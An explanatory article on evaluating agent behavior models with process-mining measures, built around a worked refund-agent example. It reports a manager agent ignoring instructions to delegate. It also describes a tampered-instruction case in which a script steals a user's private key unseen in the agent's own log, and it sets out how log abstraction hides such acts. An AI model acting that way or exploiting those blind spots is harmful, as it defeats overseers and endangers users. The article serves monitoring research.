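# Judging behavior models extracted from AI agent logs by the standards of process mining

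## What a behavior model of an agent is and what it is judged against

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. It takes a request, calls a tool such as a database search, receives the result and chooses the next step. Most agent software logs these steps. A behavior model is extracted from a set of these logs and gives a finite description of the runs an agent can produce. It can be a state diagram, a flow chart with strict rules, or a table of probabilities for the next step.

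A behavior model of an agent may be untrustworthy because it omits things the agent did, allows things the agent has never done and never could do, or copies the logs so closely that it doesn't apply to future runs. Researchers in process mining, the branch of data science that reconstructs how work proceeds from the logs of information systems, have measured these faults for about two decades, mostly in models of office work such as loan approvals and insurance claims. Their measures need only a model and a log of named, ordered steps, so anyone can compute them for an agent too. It is harder to determine whether the results mean the same thing for an agent as they do for an insurer.

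### From office logs to agent traces

The computer scientist Wil van der Aalst coined the term "process mining", and the field took shape at Eindhoven University of Technology around 1999. Its first practical algorithm for extracting a model from a log, the Alpha miner, dates from 2000, though computer scientists had already learned automata from samples of program behavior with methods such as k-Tails (1972). Syring, Tax and van der Aalst (2019) write in *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions* that over a hundred algorithms for extracting process models have since been developed, and that in the early years there was no standard way to compare their results.

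Many companies had a model of how work should go and a log of how it went. In *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, Rozinat and van der Aalst asked whether the two conform to each other, and evaluation grew out of that question. Work on it produced two techniques that are still in use. Token-based replay, from 2004, counts the places where a recorded run gets stuck in a model. Alignment, from about 2010, matches the run to one the model allows, choosing the match with the smallest total penalty for differences.

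Researchers began applying process mining in earnest to agents built on language models in 2025. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) built a toy calculator at IBM Research from three agents (a manager, a decomposer and a calculator) and ran it 290 times on a single formula, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. The views mined from these runs showed two behaviors that nobody had specified. The calculator agent sometimes called the tool for evaluating parentheses because the language model had added parentheses to the formula, which has none. In most runs, the manager agent did the arithmetic itself despite instructions to delegate.

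*Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) reduced the runs of an access-control application to a workflow with three nodes. *M2-PALE* (2026) mined the logs of game-playing programs and counted a model as fitting only if three separate replay scores all equaled 1. *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues at SAP, 2026) turned 371 runs of a simulated coffee shop with four agents into a standard event log and analyzed it with ordinary process mining tools. By August, *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) had produced automata for the agents in twelve public datasets, and *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) had produced probabilistic models of an agent that tests computers for security holes.

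### What an agent's log holds

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and sorts the contents of agent logs into five kinds: the context of the run (which agents took part, and in what state), the inputs and results of each operation, measurements such as time and token counts, any reasoning that the model wrote out, and permissions. In a log fragment from the coffee shop of Vu and colleagues, a customer's request for an espresso opens the run, and the order agent starts three milliseconds later. A call to the model GPT-4.1 follows, with 372 tokens in and 27 out, and then a 3.7-second call to a tool named process_order, with the order and the customer as arguments.

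Process mining starts by discarding most of this. According to *Conformance checking*, a review of 37 articles (Dunzer and Matzner, 2019), it needs at least an identifier for the run, a label for each step and a timestamp to put the steps in order. The label, called the activity, names a step, such as a tool call, without its details. The sequence of activities in one run is a trace, and an event log is a collection of traces in which the same trace may occur many times. The rule that maps raw entries to activities, called the activity abstraction, determines which steps are treated as the same. If it drops the arguments of a call, for example, a refund of five dollars and a refund of five thousand become the same activity.

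Take an agent that handles refund requests for a shop. It has four activities: v (verify the customer), s (search for the order), r (refund) and e (reply and end). Its log holds ten runs. In five of them the agent verified, searched, refunded and replied, which gives the trace vsre. In three it searched before it verified, svre. In the remaining two it verified, searched and replied without a refund, vse. Written compactly, the log is

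L = [vsre⁵, svre³, vse²],

that is, ten runs, three distinct traces and 38 events.

An overseer can read ten short runs without a summary. But *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a long task can exceed one hundred thousand tokens, most of them irrelevant to any particular failure. An overseer with several thousand such runs cannot read them all, and reading a few closely leaves some questions unanswered. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues illustrate this with one run of their security-testing agent. The agent checked its privileges on a machine, found that it could run any command as administrator, made one more check and took control. An analyst can follow these steps easily, but cannot tell from this run alone whether the approach always works, which observations influence the agent, or why it made a check it did not need.

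The researchers then built one model from 20 runs of the same task. Every recorded path in it ended in success, and after discovering the exploitable privileges, the agent used them immediately in only 30% of cases. That figure comes from just 20 runs, and the reason for the needless check remained unknown. But the check was a habit, which only a comparison across runs could show. Practitioners seem to want this kind of comparison. When Vu and colleagues let 18 of them explore the coffee shop's log, 78% chose variation between runs as one of the most valuable insights, compared with 50% for performance and 44% for compliance.

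### Four models of the same ten runs

The most literal model of the refund log is the trace model, which lists vsre, svre and vse and allows nothing else. The flower model is the opposite extreme. It allows v, s, r and e in any order and any number of times, so r, r, r is a valid run. (In a drawing, the activities surround a central point like petals.) Neither model is useful to an overseer, but both are useful for checking measures of quality, because a sensible measure should not give either a perfect score.

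Models that might be useful lie between these two. An automaton consists of states and labelled steps between states, and a run is a path from the start state. A directly-follows automaton has one state per activity, plus a start state. It allows a step from one activity to another if the second comes right after the first in at least one run in the log.

Cho and colleagues construct theirs by way of a tree. They first put all traces into a tree in which runs share a branch for as long as they share a beginning. For the refund log this tree has ten nodes, and the complete runs in it are exactly the three recorded traces. Next they merge all nodes that the same activity leads into. Ten nodes shrink to five (start, v, s, r and e), with eight steps between them:

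start→v, start→s, v→s, v→r, s→v, s→r, s→e, r→e.

They also drop most steps that occur only once in the log. This has no effect here because the rarest step, s→e, occurs twice. In their version a run may stop in any state, but the refund agent always finishes with e, so it makes more sense here to call a run complete only when it reaches e. The number of states depends only on the number of activities, which is why their automata for twelve datasets, some with long runs, have only 7 to 43 states.

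Adding a probability to each step turns the automaton into a Markov chain, a model in which the current state alone determines the chances of what comes next. The refund agent searched for an order ten times, then went on to the refund five times, to verification three times and to the reply twice, so the steps out of s have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. *ATLAS* learns its chains with Alergia, an algorithm that also starts from a tree but compares what happens after two nodes before merging them, so one activity can keep several states.

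An automaton is always in exactly one state, which makes it clumsy for modeling steps whose order does not matter. Petri nets handle such steps better, and 28 of the 37 articles that Dunzer and Matzner reviewed use them. A Petri net has places, which can hold tokens, and transitions, which stand for activities. A transition can fire when every place leading into it holds a token. Firing removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place the transition leads to. Some transitions, called silent transitions, move tokens but leave no event in the log.

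The concurrent net, a Petri net for the refund agent, starts with two tokens, one in the place before v and one in the place before s. Because v and s take their tokens from different places, they can fire in either order, and each puts a token in a new place after it. The refund r takes both of these tokens, so it can fire only after the agent has verified and searched. A silent transition can take the same two tokens instead, which skips the refund. Either transition puts a single token in the place before e, and e ends the run. The net allows four runs: vsre, svre, vse and sve.

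All four models reproduce all ten runs. The trace model does so because it lists them, and the flower model because it allows any sequence. In the automaton, vsre is the path start→v→s→r→e, svre is start→s→v→r→e, and vse goes directly from s to e. In the concurrent net, vsre and svre are the two orders of v and s followed by the refund, and vse takes a silent step that skips the refund. Reproducing the log alone therefore does not distinguish a list of the observed runs from a model that allows anything.

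The models differ in what else they allow. The automaton allows the sequence s, r, e, which is a search, a refund and a reply with no verification. The agent never did this. It verified right after s in the three runs that began with s, and before s in the five others that went straight from s to r. The tree has a separate s node for each of these two groups. The merge combines the two nodes into one state with the exits of both, so a path can enter s as the three runs did and leave it as the five did.

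The automaton allows seven complete runs of at most four steps, of which sre and three others (se, vre and svse) are missing from the log. It also allows unlimited longer runs, because v and s can alternate indefinitely.

| Model | Complete runs allowed | s, r, e (refund, no verification) | s, v, e (search first, no refund) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower model | unlimited | allowed | allowed |
| Trace model | 3 | excluded | excluded |
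| Directly-follows automaton | unlimited | allowed | excluded |
| Concurrent net | 4 | excluded | allowed |

The concurrent net also allows an unrecorded run, sve, which the automaton excludes because e never came directly after v. Most people would find sve harmless and sre alarming, but that judgment comes from knowing what a refund is, not from anything in the ten sequences of letters.

Cho and colleagues acknowledge the extra runs but see some benefit in them, arguing that without such joins the automaton could not replay new traces at all. This is a fair point, because a model that accepts only the runs in its log is the trace model, and it fails on the first run that differs from them.

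### The log, the model and the system behind them

Whether s, r, e is an error in the automaton depends on facts outside the log. If the shop's refund tool rejects any call that lacks a code from the verification tool, a refund without verification is impossible, and the automaton is wrong. If verification is only an instruction in the prompt, which the language model fails to follow in about one run in a hundred, s, r, e can happen, and the automaton correctly allows it. A log of ten runs of this second agent would have about a 90% chance of containing no such refund. Fournier and colleagues show that to be 95% sure of seeing a branch that occurs in a share p of runs, one needs n runs, where (1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05. For a branch that occurs in one run in a hundred, that means at least 299 runs.

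Two different agents could thus have left the same ten traces. The event log is a finite sample, and an algorithm builds the model from that sample. The underlying system is the agent together with its tools, its prompts and the tasks that customers bring, and an overseer wants to know that system's full behavior. A diagram of the corresponding parts in van der Aalst's *Mediating Between Modeled and Observed Behavior* labels the real process "unknown" and the event data "only examples". The paper defines the process as a function that assigns a probability to every possible trace, whereas a log only counts the traces that occurred.

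Process mining judges a model along four dimensions, which Polyvyanyy, García-Bañuelos and colleagues (2020), in *Entropia*, call the de facto standard:

- Fitness is how much of the recorded behavior the model can reproduce. (Some authors call it recall.)
- Precision is how little the model allows beyond the recorded behavior.
- Generalization is how well the model describes runs of the underlying system that are not in the log.
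- Simplicity is how small and readable the model is.

Fitness and precision compare the model with the log, and software can compute them because both the model and the log are available. Generalization compares the model with the system, which nobody has in full. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) draws log, model and system as three overlapping sets of behavior. Generalization is the share of the system's behavior that the model captures, and ideally discovery would recover the system itself. Reißner, Armas-Cervantes and La Rosa (2022), in *Generalization in Automated Process Discovery*, use the same picture but count only behavior that is not yet in the log, so that generalization does not measure fitness again.

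Precision has a different meaning in process mining than in most fields, where it is the share of a method's positive answers that are correct. Computing that share for a behavior model would require knowing which of its runs the system can never produce, and a log contains no examples of impossible runs, as Syring and colleagues explain. Process mining therefore lowers a model's precision score for allowing runs that nobody has recorded. The automaton loses precision for allowing s, r, e in both of the shops above, even though in one of them that run is a real danger and a model without it would be misleading.

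Work on generalization has a similar gap. Reißner and colleagues note that researchers commonly assume that a model contains no behavior outside the system. The automaton breaks that assumption for the shop with the strict refund tool. Syring and colleagues leave the system out of their framework and report that the field has no consensus on how to define generalization.

Still, dropping a dimension is a bad idea. The flower model has perfect fitness and is about as simple as a model can be, and only its low precision counts against it. The trace model has perfect fitness and precision but lacks generalization.

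### Judging the model and judging the agent

Van der Aalst distinguishes descriptive models, which aim to describe how a process goes, from normative models, which specify how it should go. If a run does not fit a descriptive model, the model needs improving, whereas if it does not fit a normative model, the agent has departed from the rule, possibly with good reason.

The refund log shows that the verdict on an agent can differ from the verdict on its model. All ten runs obey the rule that no refund may come before verification, but the directly-follows automaton extracted from them allows violations. If three of the runs were instead s, r, e, the agent would have broken the rule three times. A faithful model would then have to include the violation, even though leaving it out would make the model look better to an auditor.

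Vu and colleagues evaluated the coffee shop's agents by comparing their runs with a specification. They found that the order agent left out the step that calculates the total, and that the barista agent skipped its estimate of the preparation time. In a separate analysis of similar orders, they found 13 cases in which the barista agent made the estimate before preparing the order and 4 in which it did not. A descriptive model of these cases needs both paths, whatever the specification requires. Rule checking can also be done without a discovered model. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) scores traces directly against written constraints.

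A company that applies process mining to its invoices often has a written procedure to compare with the result, but this is less common with agents. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes an agent's "process" as emerging from the language model's decisions rather than being defined in advance. A prompt may forbid a few things and require a few others, but it seldom fixes the order of every step. An overseer checking an extracted model therefore has little to compare it with except the log, which depends on how somebody chose to name the steps.

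## Turning an agent's log into a sequence of activities

The refund log already used the names v, s, r and e, but raw logs have no such names. A raw log might record a verification as a message with a timestamp, a function name and a customer's email address, followed half a second later by a reply with an account number. Somebody has to decide which of these details matter for naming the activity. No model built from the traces can distinguish two different entries if the activity abstraction gives them the same name. But if every entry gets its own name, no two runs share a step and there is nothing to summarize.

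### Four ways to name a step

Cho and colleagues assign an activity to each message by applying fixed rules in order of priority. If the message contains a tool call, the activity is the tool's name. Otherwise, they take the name from an action tag in the text or, if there is no tag, from the command in a code block. If the message has none of these, they name the activity after the message's role and content type, such as user:text.

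The rules differ by dataset. For the airline agents in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, the researchers defined 17 activities, largely from the names of the agents' tools. The coding agent SWE-agent types free-form commands, so the researchers first sorted 175 raw commands into groups such as search, edit and execute, and ended up with 24 activities. They concede that writing the rules requires knowledge of each domain.

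With fixed rules, anyone can work out an entry's name by hand and get the same answer every time. But the rules can go wrong without anyone noticing. Cho and colleagues built one automaton from SWE-agent's successful runs and another from its failures. The first had 9 states and the second had 25. All 16 extra states are rare variants produced by parsing tool output, with names like user:versioneer and user:tool:of that look more like stray words than agent actions. The researchers interpreted the extra states as chaotic exploration by failing agents, but some of that chaos may come from the labels. In a set of smartphone runs, the last activity is named COMPLETE or INCOMPLETE, so the label shows whether the run succeeded.

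*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps far more detail. It turns each run of a coding agent into a graph called Graphectory, whose nodes are the distinct actions in the run. Two actions are distinct if their types or arguments differ, so viewing two different files makes two nodes, while viewing the same file twice makes one node with two visits. Each node stores the steps at which the agent took the action, the outcome each time, and what the agent observed. Temporal edges connect each action to the next one, and structural edges follow the project's layout from directory to file to block of code. The graph splits bundled commands into their parts. It leaves out the language model's reasoning, because every action follows some reasoning and one piece of reasoning is hard to distinguish from another.

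Such keys are too specific for comparing runs, since two bugs rarely involve the same files. Liu and colleagues therefore translate the nodes into a smaller alphabet, which they can change to suit the question. Their main alphabet has three letters, for localizing a bug (L), patching it (P) and validating the patch (V). Two runs that fixed the same bug in the Django web framework become LLLLLPPPPPLPV and LLLLLLP, and the missing V in the second shows that its agent never tested its fix.

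The letter depends on the context as well as the command. Running a test counts as localization before the agent has changed any code, and as validation afterwards. This rule is sensible, but a model mined from these letters would show that agents never run validation tests before their first patch. An overseer would learn nothing about agents from that pattern, because it is true by definition. The letters also don't distinguish between kinds of tests. Liu and colleagues read the two runs closely and noticed that neither agent ran regression tests, which check that a change has not broken anything else. The V in the longer run is a test that reproduces the original bug, but a regression test would have received the same letter.

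In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use a language model to name the activities. The model reads the steps from all runs of a task and proposes categories for the actions and for the outputs that followed. It then merges categories with similar meanings and labels every step in each run with one action category and one output category. Output categories combine a judgment of value with a target, as in EXPLOITABLE_FILE or ERROR_NONE.

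Including the output is an improvement because v in the refund log means only that the agent called the verification tool, not whether the customer passed. A refund after a failed verification would leave the trace vsre, which looks proper. Recording pairs such as "verify, passed" and "verify, failed" would reveal the failure.

The labelling is the weak point, because one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, both ran the security-testing agent and labelled its traces. If it misreads a command's output while working, it may well misread it again while labelling, and the mistake then never shows up in the log. For instance, the finding that the agent immediately used exploitable privileges in only 30% of cases is based on the cases this model labelled as exploitable. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. They did find that a much smaller language model took control of the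 target machine in 23 of 60 attempts when given step-by-step hints from the learned models, compared with 1 of 60 without hints. This is indirect evidence that the labels are useful, but many of them could still be wrong.

Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, use clustering instead. Their pipeline, TraceToChain, describes each step by a list of numbers, which either encode features such as the type of tool, the error code and whether the step was a retry, or come from a model that converts text to vectors. Ward clustering starts with every step in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. To choose the number of clusters, the pipeline computes a silhouette score. For a step at average distance a from the rest of its cluster and b from the nearest other cluster, the score is

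(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the pipeline picks the number of clusters with the highest average score.

Clustering avoids the need to write rules, but a well-separated cluster may not be meaningful. The refund agent's v and s are both quick look-ups that return a record, so they could easily end up in the same cluster if the features are ones like tool type and error code. Tran-Truong and Le tested the pipeline on controlled traces and left raw runs from public benchmarks for future work.

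In both *ATLAS* and TraceToChain, the name of an entry depends on the other entries in the batch. If an analyst adds a month of new runs and repeats the whole procedure, old entries may get new names, and the automaton may change even though the agent has not. Assigning new entries to the old categories avoids this, until the agent does something that fits none of them. Wang and colleagues make the more general point that labels based on meaning vary with the model's settings or the annotator's judgment, and that a link from each label back to its source does not guarantee that a second pass would produce the same labels.

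### High fitness at every level of detail

Cho and colleagues tested how much the choice of names matters by comparing four levels of detail: the message's role alone, the role with the content type, the role with an action label, and the tool's name. At each level they measured the automaton's fitness on runs they had not used to build it. Fitness here is the share of a run's steps that the automaton can replay before it gets stuck. On SWE-smith, a set of coding runs, fitness was 1.000 at every level. On SWE-agent it was 1.000 with roles alone and 0.999 at the other three levels.

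The three more detailed levels coincide on both datasets, so the test compares only two distinct levels on each, with 4 and 9 activities on SWE-smith and 2 and 18 on SWE-agent. Cho and colleagues conclude that the automaton is robust to the choice of names, but it seems more accurate to conclude that fitness is insensitive to the difference.

Apart from small effects of dropping rare steps, merging activities can never lower this kind of fitness. The automaton replays a trace if every adjacent pair of activities in it also occurred somewhere in the log used to build the automaton. If the pair (a, b) occurred in that log, and an analyst merges activities so that a becomes h(a) and b becomes h(b), then (h(a), h(b)) occurs in the renamed log. Every trace that replayed before the merge therefore still replays, and some that failed before now replay too. In the extreme case, an analyst who calls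 every step "step" gets an automaton with a single loop that replays any run perfectly. The tiny rise on SWE-agent, from 0.999 with 18 names to 1.000 with 2, is in the expected direction.

Fitness on unseen runs can still show that activity names are too detailed. If the names included arguments, as Graphectory's keys do, the automaton would get stuck at the first file that was not in the runs it was built from. But fitness cannot show that names are too coarse, and choosing names by fitness alone would lead to as few of them as possible.

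The question an analyst wants to answer with the model is a better guide to the level of detail. Cho and colleagues also measured how well each level helps to separate failed runs from successful ones. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is guessing. On the two coding datasets, the coarse names did about as well as the detailed ones. On four other datasets, including all three from τ²-bench, using only roles left at most three activities, and the more detailed names raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.20. Knowing which tool the agent had called helped to predict failure on those four datasets, and an analyst looking only at fitness would have discarded that information.

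### When verification and search become one activity

Suppose an analyst decides that v and s are both harmless look-ups and merges them into one activity, x, for "read". The refund log becomes

L′ = [xxre⁸, xxe²].

The log still has ten runs and 38 events, but only two distinct traces. Its directly-follows automaton shrinks from five states and eight steps to four states and five steps: start→x, x→x, x→r, x→e and r→e. The smaller automaton is easier to read than the original and reproduces all ten runs.

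To check whether the agent ever refunds a customer without verifying them, an overseer can look for a v before each r in the original log, but L′ has no v. The trace xxre stands for vsre and svre, but it would also stand for ssre, in which the agent searches twice and refunds a customer it never verified. If three of the ten runs had been ssre, L′ would be the same.

A stricter model does not help, because even the trace model of L′ accepts ssre under its new name. No quality measure can detect the problem either, because its input has not changed. The original automaton at least contained the suspicious path s, r, e, whereas the merged one contains x, r, e, which could just as well be a refund without a search.

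An abstraction can support a yes-or-no question about runs only if any two runs that it turns into the same trace have the same answer. The runs vsre and ssre violate this condition for the verification rule, but merging them is harmless if the question is whether the agent ever refunds money without looking anything up. An overseer can check the condition before mining anything by comparing the list of rules with the list of activity names. Sometimes more names are needed. If large refunds need extra approval, for example, r has to be split by amount, which leaves fewer runs to support each path.

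### What the log leaves out

Even a good activity name can only describe what was recorded. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran agents in isolated virtual machines and recorded their system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact a server. In one task, an agent had to find fabricated entries in a bibliography. The agent's own log contains a single step in which code looks up titles in Crossref, a database of scholarly publications. The system calls show that this step made 35 connections to look up seven titles.

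The same gap can hide an attack. In an example from Bühler and colleagues, tampered instructions tell the agent to run a script called sync_cache.sh. The agent's log shows one command that finished without an error, but the system calls show the script opening the user's private key and connecting to an outside server. Similarly, if the refund agent's search tool also paid out money whenever it found an order, the log would still contain vse, and a model could reproduce that trace with perfect fitness but omit the payment.

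System calls cannot simply replace the agent's log, because they also need abstraction. There are so many that AgentSpy discards frequent ones that name no file, host or program. It summarizes the rest of each run as a star-shaped graph, with the run in the middle and an edge, labelled with a count, to every command, file and host. These graphs are good enough to recognize a task, since sets of three runs of the same task were more similar than sets that included runs of another task in 92.2% of comparisons. But the graphs drop the order of events, so they could not show whether verification came before a refund.

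An analyst could restore the order of the activities from the timestamps in the raw records, but it is harder to tell which activity each record represents. If the shop's verification (v), search (s) and refund (r) tools all run on one server, the operating system may record three connections to the same host, which merges v, s and r into one activity.

Combining the two kinds of record therefore makes sense, but Wang and colleagues found only a few logging systems that do so. They also found that logs usually contain the inputs and outputs of each operation, but less consistently contain the messages between agents or the permissions behind an action. For the refund agent, recorded permissions could have shown whether the refund tool rejects unverified customers, and so whether the path s, r, e is possible. Some software tries to fill such gaps afterwards, for example by reconstructing an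 agent's reasoning from its inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues warn that the results are inferences, and that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence that nobody captured during the run.

### Parallel steps forced into one order

Many agents hand parts of a task to sub-agents that work at the same time. A trace is a single sequence, so it lists their steps in some order, usually by timestamp. Suppose the refund agent starts verification (v) at 0 milliseconds, which takes 900, and search (s) at 5 milliseconds, which takes 300. In the trace, v comes first if the software logs each call when it starts, and s comes first if it logs each call when it ends. The agent chose neither order. In the refund log, v comes before s in seven of ten runs, and if the calls ran in parallel, this figure would reflect the speed of two servers.

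A directly-follows automaton treats these accidental orderings as structure, such as the endless loop between v and s in the refund example. Longer tasks make this worse. Two sub-agents with five steps each can interleave their steps in 252 ways, and three can in 756,756 ways. The same behavior may then produce a new trace in almost every run, making a regular agent look erratic.

A partially ordered log avoids this by keeping only the order that the evidence supports. One step comes before another if it ended before the other began, or if the other step used its result. Otherwise the two have no order. Building such a log requires start and end times for each call, or links showing which calls used which results. For the parallel refund agent, vsre and svre both become v and s in no particular order, then r, then e. The two vse runs become v and s in no particular order, then e.

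Compared with the partially ordered log, the concurrent net from the refund example allows exactly the two behaviors the agent showed. Compared with plain sequences, it also allowed sve, a run missing from the log, but the partially ordered log treats sve and vse as the same behavior.

If the log contains only sequences, an analyst can try to infer the partial order. Wang and colleagues describe a method, BPOP, that does this from differences in order across repeated runs. In the refund log, v and s occur in both orders and r always follows both, which suggests that v and s are independent. But the same ten traces could come from an agent that takes one step at a time and chooses which to do first, perhaps depending on whether the customer gave an email address or an order number. Treating the steps as unordered would then omit that choice. An analyst could distinguish the two cases with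 start and end times, but not from the sequences alone.

### What counts as one run

Sub-agents also make it less clear where a run begins and ends. One sub-agent might verify customers while another issues refunds. If an analyst treated each sub-agent's session as a run, the second sub-agent's trace would be just r, and the log would contain many refunds that seem to lack verification. Treating the whole conversation as the run avoids these false alarms.

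But treating each conversation as a run also causes problems. Suppose a customer wants refunds for two orders, and the agent verifies once, searches twice, refunds twice and replies once, giving vssrre. This trace adds the step r→r to the automaton, which now also accepts vsrre, where the agent finds one order and refunds it twice. An analyst could instead treat each order as a run and get vsre for both, but the log would then contain two verifications and two replies when there was only one of each.

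With an object-centric event log, an analyst can postpone the choice. Each event lists all the objects it concerns, such as the customer, the conversation, the orders and the sub-agent. The single verification can belong to both orders without being duplicated, and the analyst can check whether each refund refers to an order that the agent had looked up. However, the standard measures of fitness and precision take a collection of separate sequences as input, so an analyst who uses them still has to pick one type of object and extract a sequence for each object of that type. The analyst can now repeat the analysis with another type, though, and see whether the result holds.

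Any way of splitting a log by agent would make some problems easy to miss. Wang and colleagues cite AgentLeak, a study of privacy in multi-agent systems, which found that sensitive data can leak through internal messages even when the final answer contains none of it. If each agent's steps form a separate trace, neither the trace with a permitted database query nor the one with an ordinary message shows the leak.

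## Fitness: does the model reproduce the recorded runs?

Once an analyst has chosen the activity names and decided where each run starts and ends, the log is a fixed collection of sequences. A model of the agent should at least be able to reproduce those sequences, and fitness measures how much of the log it can reproduce. In their review of conformance checking, Dunzer, Stierle and colleagues call fitness the most used of the four quality measures in practice.

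The simplest fitness measure is the share of recorded runs that the model reproduces from start to finish. The concurrent net reproduces all ten runs of the refund agent, so it scores 1. Suppose that in an eleventh run (s, r, e) the agent issues a refund without verification. The net does not allow this run, so the share drops to 10/11. A run with one missing step lowers the score as much as a run that doesn't match the model at all. If runs have dozens of steps, a model can nearly reproduce every run and still score 0. Most fitness measures therefore give partial credit.

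### Token-based replay

Token-based replay takes a recorded run through a Petri net one activity at a time. If the net cannot fire the next activity because a token is missing, the software adds the token, counts it and carries on. At the end it counts the tokens left over. Berti and van der Aalst (2020), in *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking*, give the fitness of a run as

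½ (1 − missing / consumed) + ½ (1 − remaining / produced).

The produced tokens include those in the net at the start, and the consumed tokens include the one the software removes at the end.

The original method, as *Scalable Alignment of Process Models and Event Logs* (2019) describes it, expects a net with one start place and one end place. The concurrent net starts with two tokens, so it needs a small addition: a start place, and a silent transition that turns the token there into two, one before v and one before s. The net still allows the same four runs. The replay of s, r, e then goes like this, with running totals:

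| Event | Produced | Consumed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token enters the start place | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The silent transition fires | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| s fires | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| r fires, after the software adds a token in the place after v | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| e fires | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| The software removes the token from the end place | 6 | 6 | 1 |

The verification never happened, so one token remains in the place before v. Both halves of the formula use 1 − 1/6, so the fitness is 0.83.

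The positions of these tokens are more informative than the score. A token is missing after v and another is stuck before v, which together point to a skipped verification. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) likewise treats a missing token as a sign that a required activity did not take place. A missing token can also mean that the activity came too late. In the run s, r, v, e, the agent refunds before it verifies. A token is again missing after v when the refund fires, but the late verification then puts a token there that nothing uses.

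Silent transitions complicate the replay. In the recorded run vse, there is no token before e when the replay reaches it, and the software has to detect that the silent skip of the refund can supply one. Otherwise it would penalize a run that the net allows. The original method searched the net's possible states for such a route, which was slow. Berti and van der Aalst compute the shortest silent routes between places in advance.

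Silent transitions also affect the score. Without the added start place, the replay of s, r, e produces and consumes five tokens instead of six, and the fitness is 0.80, although the net allows the same runs. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* gives another example in which one extra silent transition changes the result. Small differences in token-based fitness between two nets may therefore come from how the nets are drawn.

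A more serious problem is token flooding, in which added tokens make later errors look legitimate. Suppose the agent pays a refund straight away and then does everything in the proper order (r, v, s, r, e). Replay has to add two missing tokens for the premature refund, which then leaves a surplus token before e. The run scores 0.83. If the agent also replies twice (r, v, s, r, e, e), the second reply uses the surplus token without penalty, and the score rises to 0.84 despite the extra fault.

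Berti and van der Aalst deal with flooding by removing tokens that a proper run could not have left in the net, oldest first. On all five business logs they tested, plain token replay gave slightly higher fitness than alignments, for example 0.816 against 0.791 on a log of road traffic fines. With the surplus tokens removed, the two methods agreed to three decimals on four of the logs. On the fifth, a log of permit applications, replay still gave 0.862 against 0.839.

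### Alignments

Token replay deals with each step as it comes and never reconsiders. *Scalable Alignment* objects that it does not find the smallest number of errors that would explain a run, and so exaggerates the differences. An alignment does find the smallest number, by comparing the recorded run with complete runs of the model. For s, r, e and the concurrent net, one of the best alignments is:

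| Recorded run | ≫ | s | r | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run of the net** | v | s | r | e |

The symbol ≫ marks a gap. A column in which both rows have the same activity costs nothing. A recorded step with no counterpart in the model costs 1, and so does a step of the model with no counterpart in the recording. Silent transitions are free. Li, Polyvyanyy and Leemans (2025), in *Stochastic Alignments*, use these costs and compare the total to edit distance, the number of changes that turn one string into another. (Here, replacing one step with another counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.)

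The alignment above costs 1. To turn a cost into a fitness between 0 and 1, one compares it with the worst case, in which nothing matches:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (cost of the worst case).

The worst case deletes all three recorded steps and inserts the three steps of the net's shortest run, vse or sve, so the fitness is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. Token replay gives the same value on the net with the added start place, but the alignment would give 0.83 even without that place because it does not penalize silent transitions. Alignments also avoid flooding. The run r, v, s, r, e scores 0.88, and the extra reply lowers the score to 0.78.

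To find the best alignment, software builds a graph in which each node pairs a position in the recorded run with a state of the model. Each edge is one column of the alignment, and its length is that column's cost. The alignment with the lowest total cost is the shortest path from the start of both runs to the end of both.

There may be several shortest paths. The missing v could also go after s, giving the run svre and an equally short path. Some tools return all the best alignments and others return one, so an overseer who sees only one alignment should not conclude that the agent skipped verification at that exact point.

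The alignment with the fewest deviations is also not always the best explanation. For s, r, v, e, the run with the late verification, that alignment matches s, v and e and treats the refund as a single stray step. This implies that the agent had an ordinary conversation that needed no refund but issued one anyway. Token replay describes the late verification better because it shows missing and leftover tokens in the same place. Li and colleagues point out that if a model has probabilities, a path with a 10% chance that differs from the recording in three steps may be a better match than one with a 0.1% chance that differs in two. They add the path's probability to the search and let the analyst decide how much it should count.

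Costs need not all be 1. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) mentions cost functions that treat certain activities as milestones and assign a very high cost to omitting them. If a missing verification has a cost of 10, the best alignment of s, r, e has a cost of 10 out of a worst case of 15, and the fitness drops from 0.83 to 0.33. That seems closer to how a shop would see it. But someone has to choose that cost based on knowledge of the business, since nothing in the log makes v more important than s.

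### Prefix replay

Automata allow a simpler measure, which Cho and colleagues used in their test of activity names. If the automaton has a transition for k of the T steps in a run, the run's fitness is k/T, and a log's fitness is the average over its runs. The measure also works for any other model that determines whether a given step can come next. For example, the concurrent net allows s at the start but then cannot fire r. If the replay stops there, it has covered one of three steps, so the fitness is 0.33.

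A replay that stops at the first failure shows where a run left the model but ignores the steps after that, so its score depends heavily on when the first deviation happens. A run of 100 steps scores 0.01 if the second step is unexpected and 0.99 if only the last one is.

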